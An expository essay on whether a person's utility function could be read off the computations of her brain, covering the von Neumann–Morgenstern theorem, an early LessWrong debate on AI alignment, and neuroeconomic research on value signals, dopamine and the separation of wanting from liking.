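# Whether a human utility function can be defined from what the brain computes

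## What it would take to read a utility function off a brain

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe choices, and computer scientists use them to specify a machine's objective. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, have hoped to combine these uses. They would work out which computations a person's brain performs and derive from them an exact statement of what the person wants, or of how bad a pain is for her. Critics reply that people may have no utility function to find. Philosophers of mind add that there may be no fact about which computations a brain, or any other physical system, performs.

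A student burns her hand on the stove on the morning of an exam, and a friend offers her a strong painkiller. She badly wants the pain to stop, but the pill would make her drowsy, so she doesn't take it and goes to the exam in pain. If the proposal works, there is a precise answer to what she wanted that morning and how much the pain counted against it.

### Preferences as numbers

The usual reason for thinking that preferences can be numbers at all is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

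1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity. If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
4. Independence. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some chance and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C may be.

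Then there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of u over its outcomes, weighted by probability.

The student's morning has four possible outcomes. The best, passing without pain, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, failing in pain, gets 0. Continuity lets us place the other two on this scale. We ask her what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be just as good to her as passing in pain for certain. If she answers 90%, passing in pain gets 0.9. If she answers 20% to the same question about failing without pain, that outcome gets 0.2.

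Suppose her chance of passing is 80% if she stays alert and 50% if she takes the pill. Declining the pill has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72, and taking it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. She declines, which by the theorem is the right choice given her preferences.

This result provides neither a unique scale nor a separate utility for the pain, though people tend to read both into it. Multiplying all her numbers by 100 and subtracting 50 changes the values of the two options from 0.72 and 0.60 to 22 and 10, but her choice stays the same. The same holds for any positive multiplier and any added constant. Saying that an outcome has a utility of 0.9, or twice the utility of another, is therefore meaningless until somebody fixes a zero and a unit. The theorem also gives no way to compare her units with anybody else's. These limits matter a good deal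 if we hope to state how bad a pain is. Moreover, the theorem assigns utilities only to whole outcomes, so the burn has no utility of its own. Even on her own scale, relief from the pain is worth 0.1 if she passes and 0.2 if she fails.

The theorem also doesn't specify a mechanism. It shows that a utility function can summarise any preferences that meet the four conditions. The proof doesn't require the student to carry numbers in her head, multiply them by probabilities or compare totals. An agent that followed a long list of rules of thumb would have a utility function too, as long as the resulting preferences met the conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that we can find a utility function *in* a brain.

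The main reason to look in the brain, rather than just watch what people choose, is that people choose badly by their own standards. Suppose that the student minds her pain but refused the pill because she misread the label and wrongly thought it would make her drowsy. A record of her choices shows her refusing pain relief that had no drawback, and the simplest interpretation is that she does not mind the pain. People also violate the axioms, especially independence, and then no utility function fits their choices exactly. Someone with access to the mechanism might hope to find her belief about the pill in one place and her wish for relief in another, and so distinguish her errors from her values.

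### What it means for a brain to compute

That hope depends on having a way to describe a brain as a computer. A computation here is a process that moves from state to state under fixed rules, and a description of those states and rules need not mention what the machine is made of. The simplest formal version is the finite-state automaton, an abstract machine fully defined by a finite list of states and the rules for moving between them. A turnstile is a standard example. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it if it is locked, a push locks it if it is unlocked, and the other two combinations leave its state unchanged.

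A physical system implements an abstract computation when it performs that computation. A metal turnstile implements a two-state automaton because its physical conditions (bolt in, bolt out) can be paired with the automaton's states so that its physical changes follow the automaton's rules. Whether a system implements a computation therefore depends on which pairings are legitimate. Philosophers disagree about this, and Hilary Putnam argued that on a lax standard an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton.

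People can describe a system's computation in more than one way, even when they agree that it computes. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. At the computational level, a cash register does addition. Its algorithm might use decimal digits and a carry, or binary numbers, and its physical parts might be gears or transistors.

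For the student, a computational-level description might be that her brain trades relief off against her chance of passing. Several algorithms, all carried out by neurons, would fit that description and lead her to leave the pill on the table. She may form a value for each option and take the higher one. She may follow a rule she picked up from her mother, no pills before exams. Or she may picture the exam hall, feel dread at the thought of nodding off, and push the pill away without comparing the options.

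A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function belongs at Marr's top level because it specifies which options a person prefers, not how her brain chooses between them. The proposal is to work up from the bottom level to one such function. This requires the facts at the lower levels to determine the function, including when the person's choices are inconsistent and her behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

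### The steps from a brain to an objective

Written out, the route has six stages, and a different kind of fact has to support each of them.

1. *Physical state.* Somebody obtains a description of the brain: which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how their activity changes over time.
2. *Computation performed.* From the physics one derives which abstract computation the brain implements. In the student's case this would be some enormous automaton, in which the burn, the smell of the stove and the memory of last year's marks all affect the transitions.
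3. *Decision algorithm.* One redescribes that computation as an agent, with beliefs, preferences and a rule for choosing between actions. "The pill causes drowsiness" goes among the beliefs, and "let this stop" among the preferences.
4. *Utility function.* One turns the preferences into numbers over outcomes, and decides what to do where they conflict or go in a circle.
5. *Reference.* The function so far contains internal symbols, patterns of activity in a particular head. One has to say what in the world they stand for. Is the thing she values the exam, the certificate, her father's approval, or the feeling of having passed?
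6. *Objective for an AI.* One gives the result to a machine as its goal, alone or in combination with other people's functions.

Step 1 is a technical problem that is far from solved. The proposed technique, whole brain emulation, would copy a brain's workings in software to produce an "uploaded" mind. According to the LessWrong reference entry *whole brain emulation*, nobody yet knows how much detail an accurate simulation needs, and the answer will determine how hard the job is. The entry also cites a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre then at Oxford, which concluded that human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology and investment kept up. The difficulty of scanning hardly matters to whether a human utility function can be *defined*, though, because steps 2 to 5 would be just as hard with a perfect scan and a perfect simulator.

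### An early argument about the operator

In a 2014 comment-thread debate on LessWrong, an online forum where much early writing on AI alignment appeared, one contributor proposed that designers could make a safe AI by pointing it at a human, perhaps an uploaded one, and telling it to maximise that agent's utility function. They would not need to catalogue human values, but they would need a mathematical operator that takes a digitised agent and returns a utility function. The input could be the agent's inner workings, such as an emulated brain, or only its outward behaviour, such as a log of its chats. The same operator could be applied to an animal, an alien or another AI, and would return a human utility function only if given a human.

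Another contributor did not see how such an operator could work. They imagined having a big, messy file of neuron states and connections, along with a simulator that accurately predicts what the brain will do given any sensory input, and asked how to get from there to a utility function. They accepted utility as a model of someone's preferences, but the claim that a person *has* a specific utility function made no sense to them without an explanation of how the brain and the abstract function were related.

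The proposer answered that a definition is enough. The billion-billionth digit of pi has an exact definition whether or not anyone has computed it, and the proposer expected an advanced AI to take its goal in the same form, as a mathematical expression whose value it would estimate. The critic thought this was a philosophical answer to an engineering question, because building something out of "the utility function of this human" requires a way to construct that function, which might be as hard as building the whole machine. The two were partly addressing different questions. A definition nobody can yet compute may still be an advance if it is the right one, but if it is wrong, a capable AI will accurately estimate the wrong quantity.

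Others in the thread disputed the assumption that humans have a utility function to define. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and their preferences shift with the wording of a question. People on holiday will pay to learn early whether they got a job, though they can do nothing with the news until they are home. One critic wrote that nothing known about the brain suggests it has a hidden part containing a pure utility function that people then carry out poorly. The proposer replied that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, often played less than ideal moves but can still fairly be described as optimising for a win. Paying for early news can also fit a utility function, because uncertainty is unpleasant and the function can count that unpleasantness.

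The reply about the holidaymaker works, but it has a problem, which the critic pointed out a little later, when the proposer claimed that one can define a utility function for any agent. If any oddity can be added to the function as something the person cares about, then every agent trivially has a utility function. One can describe each choice in enough detail to make it unique, then assign the highest number to whatever the agent did. The student, for example, could be said to have a strong preference for leaving white pills on wooden tables on exam mornings.

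The proposer had already sketched a definition by then, in reply to an earlier complaint that the proposal had no formal statement. Let I(A, U) measure how well an agent A does at bringing about what a utility function U ranks highly. The utility function of A is then the U that maximises the probability that I(A, U) > I(R, U), where R is an agent drawn at random. In words, look for the goal at which this agent beats the largest share of random agents. A random agent placed in the student's body would hardly find the exam hall, so "pass the exam" scores well. Faced with the charge of triviality, the proposer pointed back to this formalism and held that the trivial construction fails there, because U ranks whole universes and not choices. That looks too quick. A function over universes can give top marks to just those universes in which the student does exactly what she in fact does, and almost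 no random agent will match her at that. The proposer did allow that simple functions might need extra weight, and did not claim to have the final formula. (The same researcher later offered a much more developed one, within a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism.)

Another objection in the thread was that many operators are possible, and they give different answers for the same agent. Picking the one that interprets a human correctly would already require knowing a good deal about human values. The proposer responded by asking how anyone could interpret a machine that maximises paperclips as wanting something other than paperclips. This response is somewhat persuasive for an agent that pursues one goal very competently, but less so for the student, whose behaviour mixes aims, habits and mistakes. The proposer conceded that the human utility function is only approximately defined.

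In the LessWrong discussion *Against utility functions*, one contributor suggested using the term "utility function" only for computer programs, since "good" and "better" serve well enough for humans. Another comment raised the possibility that AI systems with utility functions are more dangerous than some kinds without them. If so, step 6 would be a mistake even if all the earlier steps worked.

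The proposer addressed step 5 separately in technical posts of the time. The example was an agent that cares about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a mathematical toy world whose cells live or die by fixed rules. The agent needs a way to decide what to want if its universe turns out not to be such a grid. The proposer suggested fixing a way to decode any universe into a grid, applying the old utility function to the cells that obey the rules, and scoring the cells that break them differently, for example at zero or at a constant per cell. The agent's original preferences don't determine which of these scores to use. A person whose wants are about exams and burnt hands has the same problem in a world that physics describes as quantum fields.

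### Where the disputes fall

Putnam's rock argument is an objection to the step from physical state to computation. So is the milder claim that a brain performs several computations at once and nothing physical singles one out. Causal tests of what a network computes are an attempt to repair this step. Evidence that desire is several processes with separate machinery is a problem for the step from computation to decision algorithm. MetaEthical.AI, a formal proposal for fitting a decision algorithm to a brain, is mainly an attempt at this second step.

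Whether neurons encode the value of an option and whether pain is a quantity that people act to minimise both bear on the utility function itself. Getting from a decision algorithm to a utility function raises the planner–reward problem, which is that the same mechanism can be split in many ways into what an agent wants and how it acts on those wants. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to cover every step from physics to utility, including reference, in a single framework. Value learning, in which an AI system acquires its objective from evidence about what people value, belongs to the final step, where the practical question is how much of the chain a designer needs to complete.

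## Whether neurons encode the value of an option

The proposal would be easiest to carry out if the brain already represented the value of each option as a number. While an animal is choosing, many of its neurons fire faster or slower depending on how much an option is worth to it. Neuroscientists call this activity a value signal. Most researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, take it as evidence that the brain computes something like utility. A minority think their colleagues have misread the signals and that the brain usually chooses without assigning values.

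### Monkeys choosing between juices

The best-known value signals come from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eye sockets. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers juice A takes one drop of A over one drop of B, but switches if there is enough B. The experimenters fitted an S-shaped curve to how often the monkey chose B at each ratio of the two amounts. The monkey is indifferent where the curve crosses 50%. In one session it crossed at 4.1, so one drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B to that monkey.

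This exchange rate puts every offer on one scale, measured in drops of B. Among the 931 cells they recorded, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three types of response. At an exchange rate of 4.1, the cells would track the following quantities:

| Cell type | What the firing tracks | 1 drop of A or 6 of B (monkey takes B) | 2 drops of A or 6 of B (monkey takes A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer value (a cell for A) | Value of the A on offer | 4.1 | 8.2 |
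| Offer value (a cell for B) | Value of the B on offer | 6 | 6 |
| Chosen value | Value of the juice the monkey takes | 6 | 8.2 |
| Taste | Which juice the monkey takes | B | A |

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) review this work in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*. They report that these variables explained the activity better than many others, including the total value on offer and the difference between the two values. The activity did not depend on which side a juice was on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

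The chosen value cells are the strongest evidence here that neurons encode value. They respond similarly to one drop of A and to about four drops of B, which have little in common except that the monkey likes them equally. A cell that seems to track the value of A is weaker evidence, because it might only be tracking the amount of A, which rises with its value within a session.

Later experiments separated value from amount more directly. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) had monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the animals consumed the rewards, they tired of some faster than others, and the neurons' responses changed with the loss of value. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes a cell that responded similarly to two equally preferred bundles containing different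 amounts of juice. The signals also combine juice with other considerations. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite studies in which orbitofrontal activity reflected delay, probability and physical effort. In another study they cite, male macaques gave up juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons tracked the value implied by those choices.

Recordings alone can't show that an animal uses these signals to choose. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe some evidence that people do: patients with orbitofrontal damage, choosing between combinations of foods, violated transitivity significantly more often than matched controls. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off a similar region in mice, and the exchange rate between juices began to change erratically. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related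 to economic choices* used electrical stimulation in monkeys to establish a causal link between values and choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* added that weak stimulation disrupts the comparison of values without altering the values of the offers.

Not every choice depends on the region. Monkeys with damage to it keep their basic food preferences. Petracca (2022) notes in *The utility of goods or actions?* that the region also seems unnecessary for choosing between a large and a small reward, or for choices that training has made habitual.

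### Dopamine and the shape of a utility curve

An exchange rate between juices is not enough to define a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. To put all amounts on one scale, the experimenters have to assume that the tenth drop of a juice is worth as much as the first. The choices also involve no gambles, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives utilities from preferences over gambles.

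Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used gambles to measure utility in two monkeys. They gave 0.1 ml of juice a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then had the monkeys choose between a 50:50 gamble on those amounts and various certain amounts. On one day, one monkey was indifferent between the gamble and 0.76 ml, so 0.76 ml got a utility of 0.5. They used a gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, one between 0.76 and 1.2 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.75, and further gambles to fill in the curve. In both animals the curve was steepest in the middle and flatter at either end. It also predicted how much the monkeys valued 12 gambles that had not been used to build it.

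The experimenters then recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which respond to the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Many theories of learning use this error to update learned values. The monkeys saw cues for three 50:50 gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. When the better outcome came, the neurons responded about twice as strongly for the middle gamble (effect size 1.4) as for the others (0.7 and 0.6). Neurons that tracked volume would have responded equally to all three, because the better outcome was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average. The middle gamble lies on the steep part of the utility curve, where an extra 0.15 ml adds the most utility.

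When Stauffer and colleagues gave the monkeys juice at unpredictable moments, the responses of another 37 neurons rose with the amount of juice along much the same curve as the monkeys' utility. This is probably the closest anyone has come to finding a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility in neural activity. The researchers estimated the utility curve from the monkeys' choices, but they recorded these responses when the monkeys had no choice to make.

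Only 27 of the 83 neurons in the gamble experiment showed the pattern individually, and the responses to disappointing outcomes did not reliably follow the curve across the population. The experimenters based the main curve on 50:50 gambles because people distort probability least there, so the match does not establish whether the monkeys satisfy the theorem's independence condition. Stauffer and colleagues also acknowledge that their data cannot show that the utilities originate in dopamine neurons, which may receive them from elsewhere.

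### When the menu changes the signal

A utility function gives each outcome one number, whatever else is on offer. Firing rates are less stable. A neuron can only fire so fast, yet the same person chooses between ice creams one day and cars the next. Orbitofrontal neurons cope by range adaptation, which means that they spread their limited range of firing rates over whatever values are currently available:

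firing rate = r₀ + R × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

Here v is the value of the offer, v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest values in the current setting, r₀ is the firing rate at the lowest value, and R is the difference between the neuron's lowest and highest rates. If a neuron has r₀ = 0 and R = 20 spikes per second, an offer worth 2 produces 10 spikes per second when offers run from 0 to 4, but only 4 spikes per second when they run from 0 to 10.

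This rescaling causes a problem when each neuron adapts to the range of its own juice. It would be harmless if all the signals rescaled together, because a utility function has no fixed zero or unit. Suppose the value of juice A ranges from 0 to 4 across offers, and the value of juice B from 0 to 10. An offer of A worth 2 then produces 10 spikes per second, while an offer of B worth 3 produces only 6, so a circuit that compared firing rates would pick the worse option. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range does not alter economic preferences. Something in the decision circuit must therefore correct for the adaptation.

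Another proposed rule is divisive normalisation, which the neuroscientist Kenway Louie and colleagues adapted from research on the senses. The brain divides each option's value by a weighted sum of the values of all the options present. With equal weights and three options, a common form of the rule is:

signal for A = K × v_A / (σ + v_A + v_B + v_C)

K sets the maximum signal, and σ is a constant that keeps the signal from depending only on ratios. Suppose K = 100, σ = 2, and options A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 5.

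| | A | B | C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Signal with A and B on offer | 50 | 40 | – | 10 |
| Signal with all three on offer | 40 | 32 | 20 | 8 |

Adding C lowers the signals for both A and B and narrows the gap between them. If each signal has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10, A's signal exceeds B's about 76% of the time without C and 71% with it. Adding an option the animal doesn't want would therefore make it choose less accurately between A and B.

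Researchers disagree about whether this happens. According to *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, several studies found that choices between two options became less accurate as the value of a third option, the distractor, rose. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* reports little consensus on whether a distractor makes decisions worse or better. The neural evidence is also mixed. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports divisive normalisation in that region. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* says there is little evidence of it in the brain's valuation areas, and finds that divisive normalisation fits human learning poorly.

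A signal that obeyed this rule couldn't be a utility function, because the same signal can stand for different values. In the example, a signal of 40 means a value of 8 when there are two options and 10 when there are three. But the rule divides every option's value by the same number, so it never changes their order, and a later stage of the circuit with access to the denominator could recover the original values. The candidate for utility is then v, the quantity that goes into the formula, though which stage of a circuit we label "the value" is partly a choice of description. We have reason to believe in v only if one set of values fits the animal's behaviour across many menus.

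Some of the orbitofrontal evidence is encouraging on this point. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, offered three juices in interleaved pairs. A neuron that encoded the value of one juice did so in the same way whichever juice was the alternative. An agent that chooses by such values will have transitive preferences, since each option's value stays the same from one pair to the next.

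People do not always meet that standard. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, participants learned the values of three options and then estimated them. Their estimates for the two better options were lower when the third was worth more. The distortion is already in the participants' own estimates, so we can't assume that a later stage of the circuit corrects it. One could assign separate utilities to "A when C is poor" and "A when C is decent", but distinctions like that give us only the trivial utility function that every agent has.

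### The case that the brain does without value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Hayden and Niv argue that the brain does not normally choose by computing values, though they accept that it can compute them when it has to. By value they mean a single number for the worth of one item, on a scale common to all goods and defined without reference to the alternatives. They leave aside liking, which can differ from wanting.

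People can choose between options without computing a value for each. Economists usually claim only that people choose as if they were maximizing utility, and Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he knew the geometry. Some well-studied ways of choosing produce no overall value for any option. Someone looking for a flat might compare the candidates on rent and stop there if one is clearly cheaper, moving on to size only if the rents are close. A rule of this kind, the priority heuristic, accounts for many of the anomalies in human choices between gambles, including some intransitive choices. In the laboratory, people who can choose what information to look at tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving on to the next. If they were computing a total for each option, we would expect them to finish with one option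 before starting on another.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, defend value signals by using a different task, in which people say how much they like a single item with nothing to compare it to. To do this they must place the item on a scale, which a ranking doesn't provide. Hayden and Niv could accept this, since they allow that the brain computes values on demand. The student could rate her pain if her friend asked, even if she used no such number when she turned down the pill.

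Researchers have no measure of value that is independent of preference. They infer value from preferences, but these also reflect habit, attention and the tendency to press the same button twice. Different ways of asking people what they prefer even produce inconsistent answers, which led the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic to conclude that people construct their preferences when asked. Showing that a neuron encodes value rather than preference would require a case where the two differ and the neuron's activity tracks value, but researchers can't identify such a case without an independent measure of value. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

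Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already accepted the premise, writing that any operational measure of value requires a choice. Value could still be real. Scientists had no independent standard of temperature for checking the first thermometers either, and they made progress by finding instruments that agreed. Measures of value often disagree, so the comparison supports value neurons less than one would like. Still, the gambles in the dopamine experiment did predict the monkeys' valuations of other gambles, which is the kind of agreement one would want.

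Hayden and Niv argue that the neural recordings fit other interpretations. In an early orbitofrontal study, neurons responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, which looks like a record of preference. When monkeys see two options in turn, responses to the second reflect the difference between them. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found the same in many neurons. Most orbitofrontal cells show no relation to value, and some of those that do fire less as value rises. With only three or four options in an experiment, the firing of cells that encoded only which option was which would sometimes correlate with value by chance. Valuable things also attract attention and prompt more vigorous action, either of which could cause the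 firing.

Defenders have answers to some of these objections. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute the early result to range adaptation, since the range of rewards changed along with the pair on offer. Pessiglione and Daunizeau would expect a mixture of cells whose firing rises with value and cells whose firing falls. They simulated a network whose first layer encodes an item's features and whose second layer combines them into a value. When they matched the simulation to the weak positive correlation with value found in whole-region recordings from people, between about 50% and 66% of the simulated cells had positive correlations. In real monkey recordings the figure was 53.8%. The bundle and satiety experiments are also evidence against the idea that the cells encode only identity, because responses were alike for different bundles of equal value and changed when the value of a reward fell.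 Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a monkey that has had enough of a juice presumably also pays less attention to it.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which to their knowledge nobody had run. An experimenter would show a monkey two stimuli together for the first time, each signalling 0.1 ml of juice, and check whether the neurons respond as they do to a single stimulus that signals 0.2 ml. The test doesn't assume that utility rises linearly with the amount of juice, because both offers total 0.2 ml. But a neuron that responded only to volume would also pass, so a new combination of two different juices would be more informative.

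They also offer an alternative account of what the brain learns. In reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards, some algorithms directly adjust the tendency to take each action. In the actor–critic design, a critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation and computes prediction errors, and an actor takes an action more often if a positive error follows it. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Its behaviour is optimal, but nobody could tell from the weights that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

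Some human behaviour looks like this. In one experiment, people learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the option that won less often and the one that lost less often, they tended to take the one that lost less often, even though it was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that these people had learned tendencies, not values. However, people who learned values relative to the average of each pair would make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against absolute values than against values in general.

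The dopamine findings fit this account better than one might expect. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning requires a common scale on which different rewards can be added. A brain could then use a utility-like signal to train habits that contain no values themselves. That would make it hard to tell what the student wants, because the signal would show what had reinforced her past choices, and the mechanism that made her leave the pill on the table would contain only a tendency to leave pills there.

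### Whether firing rates are a "true" utility

The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher makes the strongest claim for value neurons. He holds that utility is "hard", meaning that the brain physically computes it, and that economists no longer need to say people choose "as if" they maximize it. A firing rate, unlike a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, has a natural zero and unit, so if utility were a firing rate, we could say that one outcome was worth twice another. Range adaptation makes this difficult, because the same value produces different firing rates in different settings. If we correct for the setting, we again have a scale whose zero and unit somebody has to choose.

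The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli calls Glimcher's quantity "true" utility as a criticism. As Petracca reports the objection, economists already distinguished decision utility, which choices reveal, from experienced utility, which concerns how outcomes feel. A neural utility adds a third measure that can disagree with the other two, without settling which is right. Suppose recordings from the student's brain showed a higher value for taking the pill than for going without, and she still did not take it. We could say that she acted against her true utility, or that the neurons encoded something else. Since researchers identified value neurons by their agreement with choices, it is hard to see why we should trust the neurons over the choice when the two conflict.

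One reasonable reply is that researchers could calibrate the student's value signals using choices she makes calmly and with good information, then rely on those signals in harder cases, such as when she has misread a label. But this assumes that the signals mean the same thing in both kinds of case, which the evidence on menus and ranges gives some reason to doubt. People would also have to decide which choices count as good ones, because neural recordings can't determine that.

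Researchers who agree that the brain computes utility have disagreed about what it assigns utility to. Petracca describes a long dispute over whether the brain values goods, such as a peach, or actions, such as grasping the peach. Early recordings by Michael Platt and Glimcher, from a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, suggested that it values actions. The orbitofrontal recordings suggested that it values goods, and Glimcher has since accepted much of that view. When the effort needed to get a reward varies, however, another region, the anterior cingulate cortex, seems to combine information about the effort and the reward. The theorem's outcomes, such as passing the exam in pain, are neither goods like a peach nor movements like grasping one.

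Choices about juice are also very different from choices about most of what people care about. Brain scans of people show value signals mainly in an area nearer the midline than the one identified in the monkey recordings, and the two areas have few connections with each other. Petracca notes that decisions based on moral values may not involve orbitofrontal value signals at all. However, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a scanning study that found such activity when people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a rescue. Those choices were hypothetical, and the participants were given two numbers that they could multiply.

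## Desire as several processes

Even if neurons encode the value of an option, a brain may hold several values for the same option, and these may differ. The student may feel drawn to the pill, expect it to feel good, reach for it out of habit, or judge that it would serve her plans. These usually occur together, so we call them all desire. Experiments can separate them, and then somebody has to decide which of them her utility function should describe.

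### Wanting, liking and learning

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) distinguishes liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal. Learning covers the associations and knowledge that let the animal predict rewards. Wanting in this sense is narrower than the everyday word. A smoker who has decided to quit, and expects little pleasure from the next cigarette, can still feel drawn to the packet.

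Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces and paws. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, while a rat that tastes something disgusting gapes. Researchers measure wanting by how readily the rat approaches something or works to get it.

An animal that no longer wants rewards can still like them and learn about them. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier research and studied what remained of reward in animals depleted of dopamine. They concluded that dopamine probably makes rewards attractive, and that it produces neither the pleasure of rewards nor learning about them. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they add that wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems that don't include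 it. They see addiction as an excess of wanting, so an addict may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

An animal can even want something that hurts it. *Wanting what hurts* (2025) describes an experiment that paired shocks from an electrified rod with laser stimulation of neurons in rats' central amygdala. The rats repeatedly climbed over a protective barrier to reach the rod, and they sought out smells and sounds associated with the shocks. The paper suggests that they wanted the rod but not the shocks, which may have been as unpleasant as ever. This makes it harder to derive utility from wanting, because the rats were drawn to the rod even though they may have disliked its shocks.

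Animals can also learn the same thing but want different things. When a lever always appears just before food, some rats go to where the food will arrive, while others go to the lever and treat it as desirable in itself. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* reports that both kinds of rat learn the link between lever and food equally well.

### The salt experiment

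In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether an animal could suddenly want something it had only ever found disgusting. They trained 12 rats in a chamber with three levers. One lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a control lever was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

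After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium shortage, a state new to these animals. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Over 80% of them also made the tongue and paw movements of liking while the lever was out. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the control lever didn't change.

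The rats tasted the salt water again only after this test, and they showed about 40 times as many signs of liking it as before. Some days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost most of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Fos rose most when sodium-depleted rats saw the salt lever, by as much as 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. Depletion without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. Fos also rose in the orbitofrontal cortex, where researchers had found value signals in the juice experiments, but this increase was not statistically significant.

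To see why this was surprising, consider the usual account of learned value. The brain stores, or caches, one number for each cue and changes it only after experience, by the rule

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference learning extends this rule to outcomes several steps away by adding the discounted value of the next situation to the reward received. Value can then spread backwards from an outcome to the events that lead to it.

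Suppose that training leaves the salt lever with a value of −2, that salt water is worth +3 to a depleted rat, and that α is 0.2. The first taste produces an error of 3 − (−2) = 5 and raises the lever's value to −2 + 0.2 × 5 = −1. A second taste raises it to −0.2 and a third to 0.44, so the rat should avoid the lever until it has tasted the salt three times. In the actual test no salt came, and with a reward of 0 the rule moves the value from −2 to −1.6 and then gradually towards zero, but never above it. Yet the rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, before the rule could have changed its value.

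Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later events, it amounts to

wanting = learned value + log κ

where κ represents the current state of the brain's motivational systems. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and wanting stays at −2. If sodium depletion raises log κ to 5, wanting becomes +3. But κ can't boost every cue by the same amount, or the control lever, whose learned value was about 0, would have become attractive too. The rat must somehow connect the salt lever in particular with its lack of sodium. Robinson and Berridge think it uses a sensory memory, of the form "this lever means saltiness", and works out afresh what saltiness is now worth.

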